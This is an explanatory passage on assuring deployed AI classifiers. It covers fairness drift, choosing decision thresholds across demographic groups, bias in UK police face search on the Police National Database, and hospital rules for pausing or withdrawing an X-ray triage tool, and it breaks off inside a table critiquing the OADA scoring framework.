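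The study shows that fairness can drift, but not how often it does in practice. Davis and colleagues built the models for research, and 91% of the operations were on men. Their analysis was exploratory, and they tested many trends without a formal correction, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%. The mix of patients also changed, with women's share of operations rising from 7.6% to 11.5%.

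In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied retraining on a much smaller scale, using data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted weeks with repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. Without retraining, the gap in detection rates between the sexes averaged 21 percentage points. Retraining on all past data reduced it to 16. The researchers say that retraining on only the latest batch consistently widened disparities, but in their table that strategy has the smallest gap between the sexes, at 13 points.

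Bilionis and colleagues also classed predictions as unstable between versions for 5.2% of girls and young women and 4.2% of boys and young men. With 496 participants, that is a difference of only two or three people, so chance could easily explain it. The gap by family income, 5.4% against 3.6%, is larger but still amounts to only a few people.

### Scanners and sites as subgroups

Equipment can matter as much as age, sex and ethnicity, which usually come first in lists of subgroups. Kelly and colleagues found no notable demographic differences between the AI and the first human reader. But the AI would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of machine for further tests, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. They call this a doubling, although the increase is closer to 70%. With 4,692 women scanned on the newer machine and 77,840 on the older one,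 the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between the two groups of women could explain it, because nobody assigned them to machines at random.

Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at 12 London sites in 2023–24 without letting its output affect patients' care. With the initial thresholds, which were chosen from older data, the AI's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team changed the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

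An AI's performance can change even when the scanner is not replaced. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that a software upgrade on mammography equipment roughly tripled the recall rate of a commercial AI, and that a new decision threshold brought it down from 47.7% to 13.0%. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reported that separate thresholds for three devices cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found several software versions in use at once on one manufacturer's machines, so recording only the scanner model may not be enough.

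Ardic and Dinc argue that monitoring by scanner maker, device type and image quality can be as important as monitoring by demographic group. It is often easier too, because scanner details usually come with the image file, whereas Kelly and colleagues found ethnicity data inconsistent or incomplete at NHS sites. The hospital can also detect a jump in the recall rate within weeks, before it knows who had cancer. It should therefore name each scanner, with its software version, as a subgroup under Claim 1.2.

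### What to do while a subgroup is undetermined

If "too few cases" counted as a pass, the smallest groups would get the least protection. Roy and colleagues warn that an audit may find nothing because there is no disparity, because it tested the wrong features, or because the group was too small; the printed result looks the same in each case.

Kelly and colleagues report "no systematic demographic disparities" in their summary. This is accurate, but for two subgroups the data could not rule out that the AI's sensitivity was more than 5 points below the first human reader's. In the mixed-ethnicity group it was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one cancer out of 21, and the interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference. In the most deprived tenth of areas the AI found more cancers than the reader, but the interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. Kelly and colleagues attribute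 the result for the deprived areas to chance because neighbouring tenths showed no similar trend. That is reasonable, but the AI's performance for both groups is still undetermined.

The hospital should enter "undetermined" under Claim 1.2, with the count, the interval and the number of scans it still needs. It also has to decide how to use the tool in the meantime. The Bayesian calculation from the first quarter's overall results, applied to 6 of 40, gives about an 11% chance that the tool meets the bound for women under 40. The two pooled estimates give about 78% and 43%. If wrongly keeping the tool and wrongly restricting it were equally harmful, the hospital would keep it only if the chance were above 50%. The decision therefore depends on how closely the hospital thinks these women resemble other patients.

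With that much disagreement, an easy precaution makes more sense than a debate about σ. A radiologist could read unflagged X-rays from women under 40 within an hour or two instead of within the day. At about 400 X-rays a quarter, that is at most four or five a day. The hospital should also set a date for the next verdict and decide now what it will do if the claim is still undetermined by then.

*An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a protocol for a pilot in Oman, calls for reviews of named subgroups every six months and a pause for any group in which reviewers detect a meaningful disparity. This is stricter than many plans, but it does not protect groups with too few cases to reveal a disparity. The protocol would be safer with a second rule for those groups.

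Some groups will never have enough cases. If patients with a rare lung disease had six urgent scans a year, the hospital would need more than 20 years to collect 140. Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, argue that statistics alone cannot establish fairness, and set out an assurance case that draws on wider evidence. For these patients, the hospital could use test images pooled from specialist centres and have a radiologist review each miss. Until it has such evidence, it should give their scans the same priority it would without the tool.

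## Choosing a decision threshold when groups differ

The hospital's X-ray tool gives each scan an urgency score from 0 to 100 and flags every scan that scores above a decision threshold. All the counts from the first quarter were made with the threshold set at 50. At a different threshold, the same software would have missed a different number of urgent scans.

Three measures describe its errors:

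- The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of urgent scans that the tool does not flag.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-urgent scans that it flags.
- The predictive value is the share of flagged scans that turn out to be urgent.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false flags. The number of extra false flags per avoided miss depends on the spread of the scores, which can differ between groups.

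The hospital stores the scores, so it can recount the first quarter's 4,000 scans at a threshold of 40 without changing the live tool. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Threshold 50 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 40: urgent scans missed | 6 of 40 (15%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Women under 40: non-urgent scans flagged | 36 of 360 (10%) | 54 of 360 (15%) |
| Other patients: urgent scans missed | 18 of 360 (5%) | 9 of 360 (2.5%) |
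| Other patients: non-urgent scans flagged | 588 of 3,240 (18%) | 972 of 3,240 (30%) |

Suppose the hospital also adds the claim its case lacked, that the tool wrongly flags no more than 20% of non-urgent scans in each group. At a threshold of 50, the tool misses too many urgent scans from women under 40, and at a threshold of 40, it wrongly flags too many scans from everyone else. Neither threshold is acceptable for both groups, even if the hospital treats the observed rates as accurate, which 40 scans hardly justify.

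The hospital could use a threshold of 40 for women under age 40 and 50 for everyone else. That would meet all four limits and add only 21 flags a quarter, 3 of them on urgent scans. Lowering the threshold for everyone would add 414 flags to find 12 more urgent scans.

If the tool scores young women's urgent scans too low, the same score doesn't mean the same risk for them as for other patients. This is a reason to use separate thresholds, though some people would object that two patients with the same score should get the same treatment. British equality law protects both age and sex, so the hospital should take legal advice before setting separate thresholds. Staff would also need to know which group each case belongs to, which is much harder when the case is a photograph of an unknown suspect.

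### Why the measures can't all be equal

It would seem fair to require the same miss rate, false positive rate and predictive value in every group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this is generally impossible when the groups have different base rates. A base rate is the share of cases that are truly positive, such as the share of scans that are urgent. If p is the base rate, the measures are related by

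false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − predictive value) / predictive value] × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose the tool has a predictive value of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.2 at two clinics, each with 700 scans. At the first clinic the base rate is 0.2, so 140 scans are urgent and the tool flags 112 of them. Because only 70% of its flags are correct, it also flags 48 of the 560 non-urgent scans, a false positive rate of 8.6%. At the second clinic the base rate is 0.4. The tool flags 224 of 280 urgent scans and 96 of 420 non-urgent ones, a false positive rate of 22.9%.

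The hospital could instead require a false positive rate of 8.6% at both clinics. The second clinic would then have only 36 false flags, and its predictive value would rise to 86%. But a flag would be more trustworthy at one clinic than at the other. The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as equal base rates or a tool that never raises a false alarm.

Chouldechova's result rules out equality between the groups, but it still allows upper limits on each group's error rates. For example, both clinics meet limits of 20% on misses and 25% on false positives. Limits can still be very hard to meet when the base rate is low. If only 1% of scans were urgent, a predictive value of 0.7 with a 20% miss rate would require a false positive rate of about 0.35%.

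The hospital therefore has to decide which errors to limit most tightly, which depends on who they harm. Missing an urgent scan harms the patient who was scanned, whereas a wrong match from police face recognition software may harm someone with no connection to the photograph.

### Testing face search on the Police National Database

British police use retrospective facial recognition to identify people in images from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbells. Software compares each image with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database (PND). Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes large numbers of people whom police never charged with a crime.

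The software returns candidates whose similarity scores exceed a face-match threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the PND's algorithm, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, at several thresholds. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a database of about 180,000 police custody images. It balanced the database to include about 30,000 images for each of the six combinations of sex and ethnicity (Asian, Black and White).

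In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the same person, so the software should have found it. In another 3,914, it contained none, so any match was wrong. With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513. The results with a threshold were:

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match: everyone | Asian people | Black women | Black men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
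| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no wrong matches, but it found the right person in only 87% of searches for Black people, compared with 91% for White people and 98% for Asian people. At 0.80, it found the right person nearly equally often in each group, but wrong matches were much more common in some groups than in others.

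Differences in base rates don't explain this gap. The laboratory measured wrong matches only in searches for people who were not in the database, so the share of people who were in it could not affect the result. Chouldechova's identity therefore doesn't make the gap unavoidable, and a better algorithm could remove it.

The gap also affects how much an officer should trust a match. Suppose half of the people police search for are in the database. At a threshold of 0.70, with the laboratory's error rates, a search that returned anyone would find the right person about 92% of the time for White men but only 58% of the time for Black women.

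The laboratory tested only 60 Black women, and the 95% interval around their 9.9% wrong-match rate runs from roughly 5% to 15%. The rate for White women at the same threshold was 0.1%, or about one wrong match. Black women clearly had more wrong matches, but the often-repeated ratio of almost 100 to 1 is very imprecise.

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if performance doesn't vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if it is inconsequential for the people affected. The second criterion is too lenient. At a threshold of 0.85, Black women had a wrong-match rate of 1.2%, while the other five groups had rates between 0% and 0.4%. The laboratory describes this variation as too small to assess as statistically significant. With 60 people, the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that the groups are treated alike.

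A wrong match usually falls on someone in the same demographic group as the person in the image, so the harm also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, if searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and White men 29%. It concludes that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But in the arrest figures it used, Black women were about 1% of those arrested and White men 69%, so the algorithm would still add a large disparity.

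Real searches will not match the laboratory's figures exactly. The laboratory used mostly clear images, while police often have a blurred still. The PND is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so each search is more likely to find the wrong person with a similar face.

### Raising the threshold, then lowering it

Police had some warning that the threshold mattered. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, a 2023 laboratory test of a different company's algorithm also found a significant imbalance between groups at lower thresholds. The Home Office's 2022 tests of the PND system had found more false positives for women than for men.

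Wilding and Boffey used internal police documents to describe what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the decision the following month. In its documents, the NPCC acknowledged the reduction in bias but said the change "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

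The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how effective the searches were, because a possible match may be the wrong person. Out of every 100 searches, 56 returned a possible match before the change and 14 after it. If the higher threshold kept 92% of genuine matches, as 0.90 did in the laboratory, at most about 15 of the 56 were genuine. At least about 41 would then have been wrong, and police would have lost at most about one genuine match by raising the threshold.

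But genuine matches from blurred images tend to score lower. If the higher threshold kept only a quarter of them, all 56 possible matches could have been genuine, in which case police would have lost 42 real leads. The published percentages fit either account, and the right decision could differ between them.

Police could have found out by running searches at both thresholds on closed cases in which other evidence had established who was in the image. The sample would need to include cases that officers solved without face search. Otherwise it would mostly contain people whom the lower threshold had helped to find.

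Police could also have considered more than two settings. In the laboratory, moving from 0.80 to 0.85 cut wrong matches from 2.7% to 0.2% and reduced the hit rate only from 99.0% to 97.4%. The best setting for CCTV images may be different, but police could have looked for it. Mapping the settings at which a verdict holds, which Alsayed calls finding "Threshold Stability Zones", is useful for this kind of search.

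### Relying on human checks

On 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias, the Home Office published the laboratory's report alongside a consultation on expanding police use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* called the release "massive and poorly-communicated".

In its summary, the Home Office said that the algorithm was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using, but according to the summary, the software at the police's setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where wrong matches were common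 for Black women. The "limited set of circumstances" therefore appears to include ordinary use.

The Home Office's main defence was that officers don't act on the software's output alone. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigator reviews any match the operator confirms. Both must treat the match as intelligence rather than evidence and look for corroboration before acting. The Home Office said these safeguards had always been in place and reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person. Police reissued the training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to inspect the practice.

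This argument is reasonable in principle. The hospital's case also relies on people to catch the tool's errors. A wrong match that an operator rejects within a minute does much less harm than one that leads to an arrest, while a missed suspect may go on to hurt someone. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches. But nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match.

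The Home Office gave no measurements of how well the checks worked, and the laboratory had excluded the checks from its test, so nobody could tell whether they were good enough to justify the lower threshold.

The ICO, the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before it replied. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. Essex Police was more cautious with a different use of the technology, pausing live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

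In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not make enough corroborating enquiries before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. Inspectors also found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces.

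The Home Office had said that officers must "always" seek corroboration. If the assurance case claimed that they always do, these findings would refute that claim, but they don't show how often the checks fail. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, so even a small failure rate could affect many people.

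### What evidence about the checks would have been enough

To support the claim about human review, police would need to know how many wrong matches operators reject, and whether this differs by group. They could mix known wrong matches into operators' ordinary work without telling them which ones, and count how many each operator accepts. They would have to use realistic images and the current threshold, because a lower threshold also brings in less similar faces, which are easier to reject.

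Even very good reviewers might not remove the disparity. At the laboratory's rates for a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would produce 99 wrong matches, compared with about one for White women. If the officers reviewing the matches rejected 95% of the wrong ones in both groups, about five per 1,000 searches would remain for Black women and one per 20,000 for White women. Far fewer people would be at risk, but the ratio would stay the same. If officers found it harder to tell Black women's faces apart than White women's, the ratio would increase.

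A second reviewer helps less when the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If a trained operator and an investigator each accept 5% of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.25%. But an investigator who knows that the operator has confirmed a match may simply agree, so police should test the two steps together as well as separately.

They should also follow real matches to their outcome and count, by group, how many people officers questioned or arrested before ruling them out. This requires good logs, but Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said police were not logging their use of the technology, so people could become suspects without knowing why. If she is right, the absence of reported wrongful arrests is only weak reassurance.

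### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office also said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm, which could run at settings with no significant variation between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of the algorithm for the Home Office's planned national face-matching service. The test used the same volunteers and almost the same database. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, the algorithm found the right person in all 3,513 searches and returned no wrong matches in the other 3,914.

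This is a large improvement, and it undermines the idea that police must choose between useful leads and equal treatment. But it holds only for a range of thresholds. At a threshold of 2,010, the wrong-match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although the differences by ethnicity and gender were not statistically significant. If genuine matches from CCTV score lower than those from the laboratory's clear photographs, police may want to lower the threshold below the safe range, and the dispute over useful leads and equal treatment could resume.

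Finding no wrong matches among 60 Black women is also compatible, by the rule of three, with up to 5% of Black women being prone to a wrong match. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) goes too far in describing its new retrospective algorithm as proven to be "without bias". It should state the threshold, the kind of image and the uncertainty that apply to this claim.

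That announcement, from November 2026, says forces can start using the new algorithm in 2027. By then, they will have kept using the old one for more than two years after police chiefs learned of its bias. Upgrading the old algorithm might have been quicker, although someone would still have had to test the newer version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec released the tested version in 2020 and has updated it several times since. The government also plans to require independent bias testing and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules.

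### The decision as an assurance judgement

If the police had written an assurance case for face search in 2024, the dispute would have involved three claims:

| Claim | At the higher threshold | At the lower threshold | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches produce enough useful leads | In doubt: 14% returned a possible match | Uncertain: 56% did, but some were wrong | How many possible matches were genuine |
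| No group bears far more wrong matches than others | Better supported | Contradicted by the laboratory test | Wrong matches by group on real police images |
| Officers reject wrong matches before these cause harm | Less depends on it | The whole case depends on it | Tests of officers' decisions, by group |

Lowering the threshold made the case for the deployment depend mostly on the claim about human review, which no published measurements supported. Police chiefs may have been right that they lost important leads at the higher threshold. But police forces that wanted the lower threshold should have had to show both that those leads were genuine and that officers could catch the extra wrong matches. The people at risk couldn't object, because they didn't know about the bias or the decision.

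The police should have recorded both thresholds, each group's error rates at each, and an estimate of the genuine leads they would lose. They should also have recorded the evidence on human review, the intermediate thresholds they had considered, who accepted the remaining risk, and when they told the regulator. Above all, the decision needed an expiry date. If the October 2024 return to the lower threshold had expired after three months, police chiefs would have had to produce evidence about human review by January 2025 or raise the threshold again.

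## Deciding whether to continue, restrict, pause or withdraw

When police chiefs returned to the lower face-match threshold, they kept a system running while the evidence contradicted one of its claims and nobody had tested another. An organisation should make a choice like that openly, by stating the system's deployment state, which is what the system is currently allowed to do. This can be one of four things:

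- Continue: the system runs as the assurance case describes.
- Continue with restrictions: it runs for fewer cases, at a different threshold, or with extra human checks.
- Pause: staff stop acting on its output, but it stays installed and can return once stated conditions hold.
- Withdraw: the organisation ends the deployment, and bringing the system back would require a new assurance case.

To decide whether to continue, restrict, pause or withdraw a system, staff need to consider the verdict on a claim together with how bad the harm is, whether an easy precaution would protect the people affected, and what would replace the system. Suppose the hospital's radiologists fall behind and leave unflagged X-rays unread for two days. This casts serious doubt on Claim 1.3, that a radiologist reads every scan. Since pausing the tool would not get any of those scans read, a better response is to move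 the oldest ones to the front of the queue.

### Triggers agreed in advance

The hospital can work through most of these questions before anything goes wrong. Its list of triggers might look like this:

| What staff find | New state | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is running a version the hospital has not approved | Pause until the approved version is back | Any radiologist on duty |
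| More than 10% missed in a subgroup, even if the claim is only undetermined | Restrict for that subgroup | Head of radiology |
| Claim 1.1 contradicted (52 or more of 400 missed) | Pause, unless the old process is worse | Head of radiology |
| A pause has lasted six months without a successful fix | Withdraw | The hospital's AI committee |

The last row includes a time limit because a pause is easy to extend. Extending the pause means nobody has to admit that the purchase was a mistake, but staff may gradually forget how to work with the tool.

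The University of Michigan's hospital paused its AI sepsis alerts in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, after complaints that there were too many. The alerts came from a model made by Epic, a medical records company, that warns staff of possible sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* describes a study of 24 hospitals in which daily alerts rose 43% in the three weeks after a hospital's first COVID-19 case, while the number of patients fell 35%. There were therefore about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient as before.

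A trigger based on alerts per patient, set at perhaps 1.5 times the usual level for a week, could have prompted a decision without anyone having to complain. But it would have been a poor reason for an automatic pause, because the patients still in hospital may have been sicker than usual, in which case some of the extra alerts were correct. Triggers like this should start an urgent review. Automatic pauses suit facts that need no interpretation, such as an unapproved version number.

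### Who can change the state

At Michigan, a committee that governs clinical AI made the decision, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. A committee can hear from several sides, but it may take days to meet. The hospital could therefore let any radiologist on duty pause the tool for up to 48 hours. The head of radiology would have to confirm or end the pause within that time. Only the committee could lift a longer pause or a restriction. If nobody decides in time, the more cautious state should stay in force.

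This makes it easier to stop the tool than to restart it, which is sensible if a short pause does little harm. People who lose something from a restriction will usually speak up, as police forces did when they lost leads. The committee should include someone to represent the patients at risk and someone who had no part in buying the tool. The vendor can give evidence but shouldn't vote.

An operator can pause a deployment without waiting for a regulator. Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition before the ICO audited the force. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that academics had found the cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the last deployment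 before the pause was on 26 August 2025, and the ICO's audit document made the pause public. Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the force was set to resume after revising its policies and updating the software.

A police force can revise its policy and update its software without reducing the bias. A better condition for restarting would be a result, such as keeping the gap in identification rates between groups below a set limit. The hospital should write down its own condition on the day it pauses the tool, before anyone becomes impatient to use it again.

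### Rules that stop a system flipping between states

Suppose the hospital restricts the tool for women under 40 whenever it misses more than 10% of their urgent scans in a quarter, and lifts the restriction whenever the figure is 10% or less. If the true miss rate is 10% and there are 40 urgent scans a quarter, the tool will miss 5 or more in about 37% of quarters. The hospital would then impose or lift the restriction in about 47% of quarters, purely by chance. Staff would have to keep learning new procedures and would probably stop taking the restriction seriously.

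The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different conditions for entering and leaving a state. A thermostat does this when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The hospital could impose the restriction when the observed miss rate goes above 10%, but lift it only when the data support the claim. With four quarters of data, or 160 urgent scans from women under 40, that means at most 8 misses. A tool with a true miss rate of 10% would have only about a 2% chance of passing.

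The drawback is that good tools can stay restricted too. Even if the tool's true miss rate for these patients were 5%, the same as its observed rate for other patients, it would have about a 41% chance of failing the check after a full year. That may be acceptable if the restriction has only minor consequences. If the consequences are serious, the hospital should look for more data, such as results from other hospitals using the same version, so that it can decide sooner.

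### What a pause or withdrawal costs

Switching a system off carries its own risk, because patients lose the help it was giving them. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) estimated how a tool much like the hospital's affects waiting times. They simulated about a million chest X-rays, using the patient flow and reporting speeds of a university hospital in Hamburg. Patients with a collapsed lung waited an average of 80 minutes for a report when scans were read in order of arrival and 36 minutes when AI sorted the queue, so withdrawing the tool would more than double their average wait.

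But the AI missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and those scans went to the back of the queue. The longest wait for a patient with a collapsed lung rose from 890 minutes to 1,178. Changing the threshold so that the AI missed only 5% increased the longest wait to 1,293 minutes. Baltruschat and colleagues also tested a cap on waiting time, which moved any scan that had waited too long to the front. The cap cut the longest wait to 979 minutes and raised the average only to 38.5 minutes. A hospital worried about missed scans could therefore add a cap before it considers withdrawal.

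A randomised trial found much less benefit from prioritisation. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff requested at five NHS trusts. The trial switched AI prioritisation on or off at random each day. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan either way. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

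Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI prioritisation for these patients. With only 558 cancers, they could not rule out an effect anywhere from about 17% faster diagnosis to 16% slower. The AI analysed the X-rays in both arms, so the trial does not estimate what a hospital would lose by withdrawing it altogether. Radiologists reported 53 of the cancer patients' X-rays as normal although the AI had marked them abnormal, and those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. A hospital could reasonably stop using the AI to prioritise X-rays but continue using it to detect abnormalities.

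For other conditions, withdrawing the AI could do great harm. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which AI reduced the median time to detect bleeding in the brain from 512 minutes to 19. If the AI caused that improvement, even pausing it for a few days could seriously harm patients.

The benefit of a triage tool evidently depends on what happens after it flags a case, so the hospital can't rely on a figure measured elsewhere. With ethical approval, it could switch prioritisation off on randomly chosen days, as the trial did, and measure how much longer urgent patients wait. It should do this while the tool is working well, because by the time a claim fails, people will already disagree about whether to keep the tool, and there may be no time for a trial.

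### The hospital's decision

After the first quarter, Claim 1.1 is supported and Claim 1.2 is undetermined, and the head of radiology has to decide what to do. The tool had flagged 1,000 of the 4,000 scans for urgent reading. If the alternative is to return to the referring doctors' handwritten marks, with the miss rates from the earlier example, the options look like this:

| Option | Urgent scans missed, women under 40 | Urgent scans missed, other patients | Scans in the urgent queue |
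|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 6 | 18 | 1,000 |
| Lower the threshold to 40 for women under 40 | 3 | 18 | 1,021 |
| Read all scans from women under 40 urgently | 0 | 18 | 1,330 |
| Pause the tool and use the doctors' marks | 7 | 25 | Depends on the doctors |

Pausing the tool would be worse for both groups, including the women the pause is meant to protect. Continuing unchanged would leave those women with a miss rate that may be well above the bound. Lowering the threshold is efficient, but the figures supporting it come from recounting the same 40 scans that revealed the problem, and the change needs legal advice first.

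The head of radiology therefore restricts the tool. Radiologists will read every chest X-ray from a woman under 40 within two hours, and the tool will still set the reading order for everyone else's scans. The department already reads every scan within the day, so the restriction creates no extra reading, but it makes the urgent queue a third longer, and some other patients will wait longer. Baltruschat and colleagues found that prioritisation loses almost all its benefit when nearly every scan counts as urgent, so the hospital could not keep adding groups to the urgent queue indefinitely.

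The restriction also adds to the assurance case the claim that radiologists read these scans within two hours. Staff can check this claim against the times in the reading log. If the department misses the target every night, these women have much less protection than the restriction was meant to give them.

The tool should keep scoring the women's scans in the background, where the radiologists can't see the results. Otherwise the hospital would collect no more evidence about Claim 1.2, and the restriction could never end. The head of radiology sets a review for the end of the next quarter. If the tool missed 8 or more of that quarter's 40 urgent scans, Claim 1.2 is contradicted and the restriction stays until the vendor supplies a fix.

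### Operational AI Deployment Assurance

The head of radiology compared options by counting the people who would be harmed under each. Alsayed's Operational AI Deployment Assurance (OADA) instead uses a score to help people choose between five deployment states. The score is not meant to automate the decision. Alsayed founded Ducaltus, an assurance business, and so has a commercial interest in such frameworks.

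One of its inputs is the Fairness Disagreement Index (FDI), from Alsayed's *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026). The FDI is meant to capture how far different measures of performance disagree about which groups a system treats well or badly. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each measure, such as accuracy or the false positive rate, rescale the groups' results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
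2. For each pair of measures, take the difference between the rescaled results in each group, and average it over the groups.
3. Rank the groups under each measure, and average the differences in rank in the same way.
4. Give the two averages equal weight, then average over all pairs of measures.

An FDI of 0 means perfect agreement. The FDI has no upper limit, because groups can differ by more than one place in the rankings. Alsayed calculated it for two face-recognition models on a standard set of photographs. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names. The FDI was 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and 0.99 to 1.05 for the other, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

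Part of that may come from how the index handles accuracy. In Alsayed's table of representative results, accuracy falls from 90% in the first group to 83% in the fourth, while both error rates rise steadily, so the first group does best and the fourth does worst on all three measures. But because a higher value is better for accuracy and worse for error rates, the formula as printed ranks the groups in opposite orders and gives an FDI of about 0.91. Converting accuracy to an error rate first gives an FDI of about 0.02, but Alsayed does not mention this step.

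The table also contains impossible figures. A group with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3% must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%, whatever the mix of cases, but the table gives 90%.

OADA combines the FDI with three other quantities in a Deployment Assurance Score (DAS):

DAS = α(1 − FDI) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − TSZ)

ΔFPR and ΔFNR are the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between the groups with the highest and lowest rates. TSZ, named after the Threshold Stability Zones, is the absolute rate at which FDI changes with the decision threshold, |∂FDI/∂t|. The four weights add up to 1. Alsayed says they reflect "governance-oriented domain interpretation" but does not publish their values.

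TSZ depends on the units of the threshold. Relabelling a scale of 0 to 1 as 0 to 100 would make TSZ a hundred times smaller. With equal weights, that change alone would raise the baseline model's score, shown below, from 0.48 to 0.58.

The face-recognition experiments link the states to ranges of the threshold:

| State | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable | 0.78–0.90 | Continue with standard monitoring |
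| Restricted | 0.72–0.78 | Apply restrictions and more oversight |
| Reassessment Required | 0.55–0.72 | Reassess the system and review mitigation |
| Escalated Governance | 0.35–0.55 | Escalate and restrict |
| Blocked Deployment | 0.20–0.35 | Prevent or suspend use |

Alsayed attaches actions to the states, which many monitoring plans do not do. However, someone on a night shift would struggle to tell whether a system under "Reassessment Required" is on or off. Elsewhere, Alsayed lists six states, some with different names.

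The threshold ranges have descriptions such as "stabilised disagreement behaviour" but no error rates. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, high thresholds brought the gap between groups in false positive rates close to zero but the gap in false negative rates close to one. A gap of one means the system misses everyone in one group and nobody in another. That paper tested a different model on different photographs, so the "Deployable" range may not have this problem, but nobody should use it without seeing the false negative rates.

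### Checking the published scores

Alsayed then compares a baseline face-recognition model with two attempts to fix it. The first, balanced batch sampling, evens out the mix of groups in each batch of training images. The second, focal loss, gives more weight in training to images that are harder for the model to recognize.

| | Baseline | Balanced sampling | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.1% |
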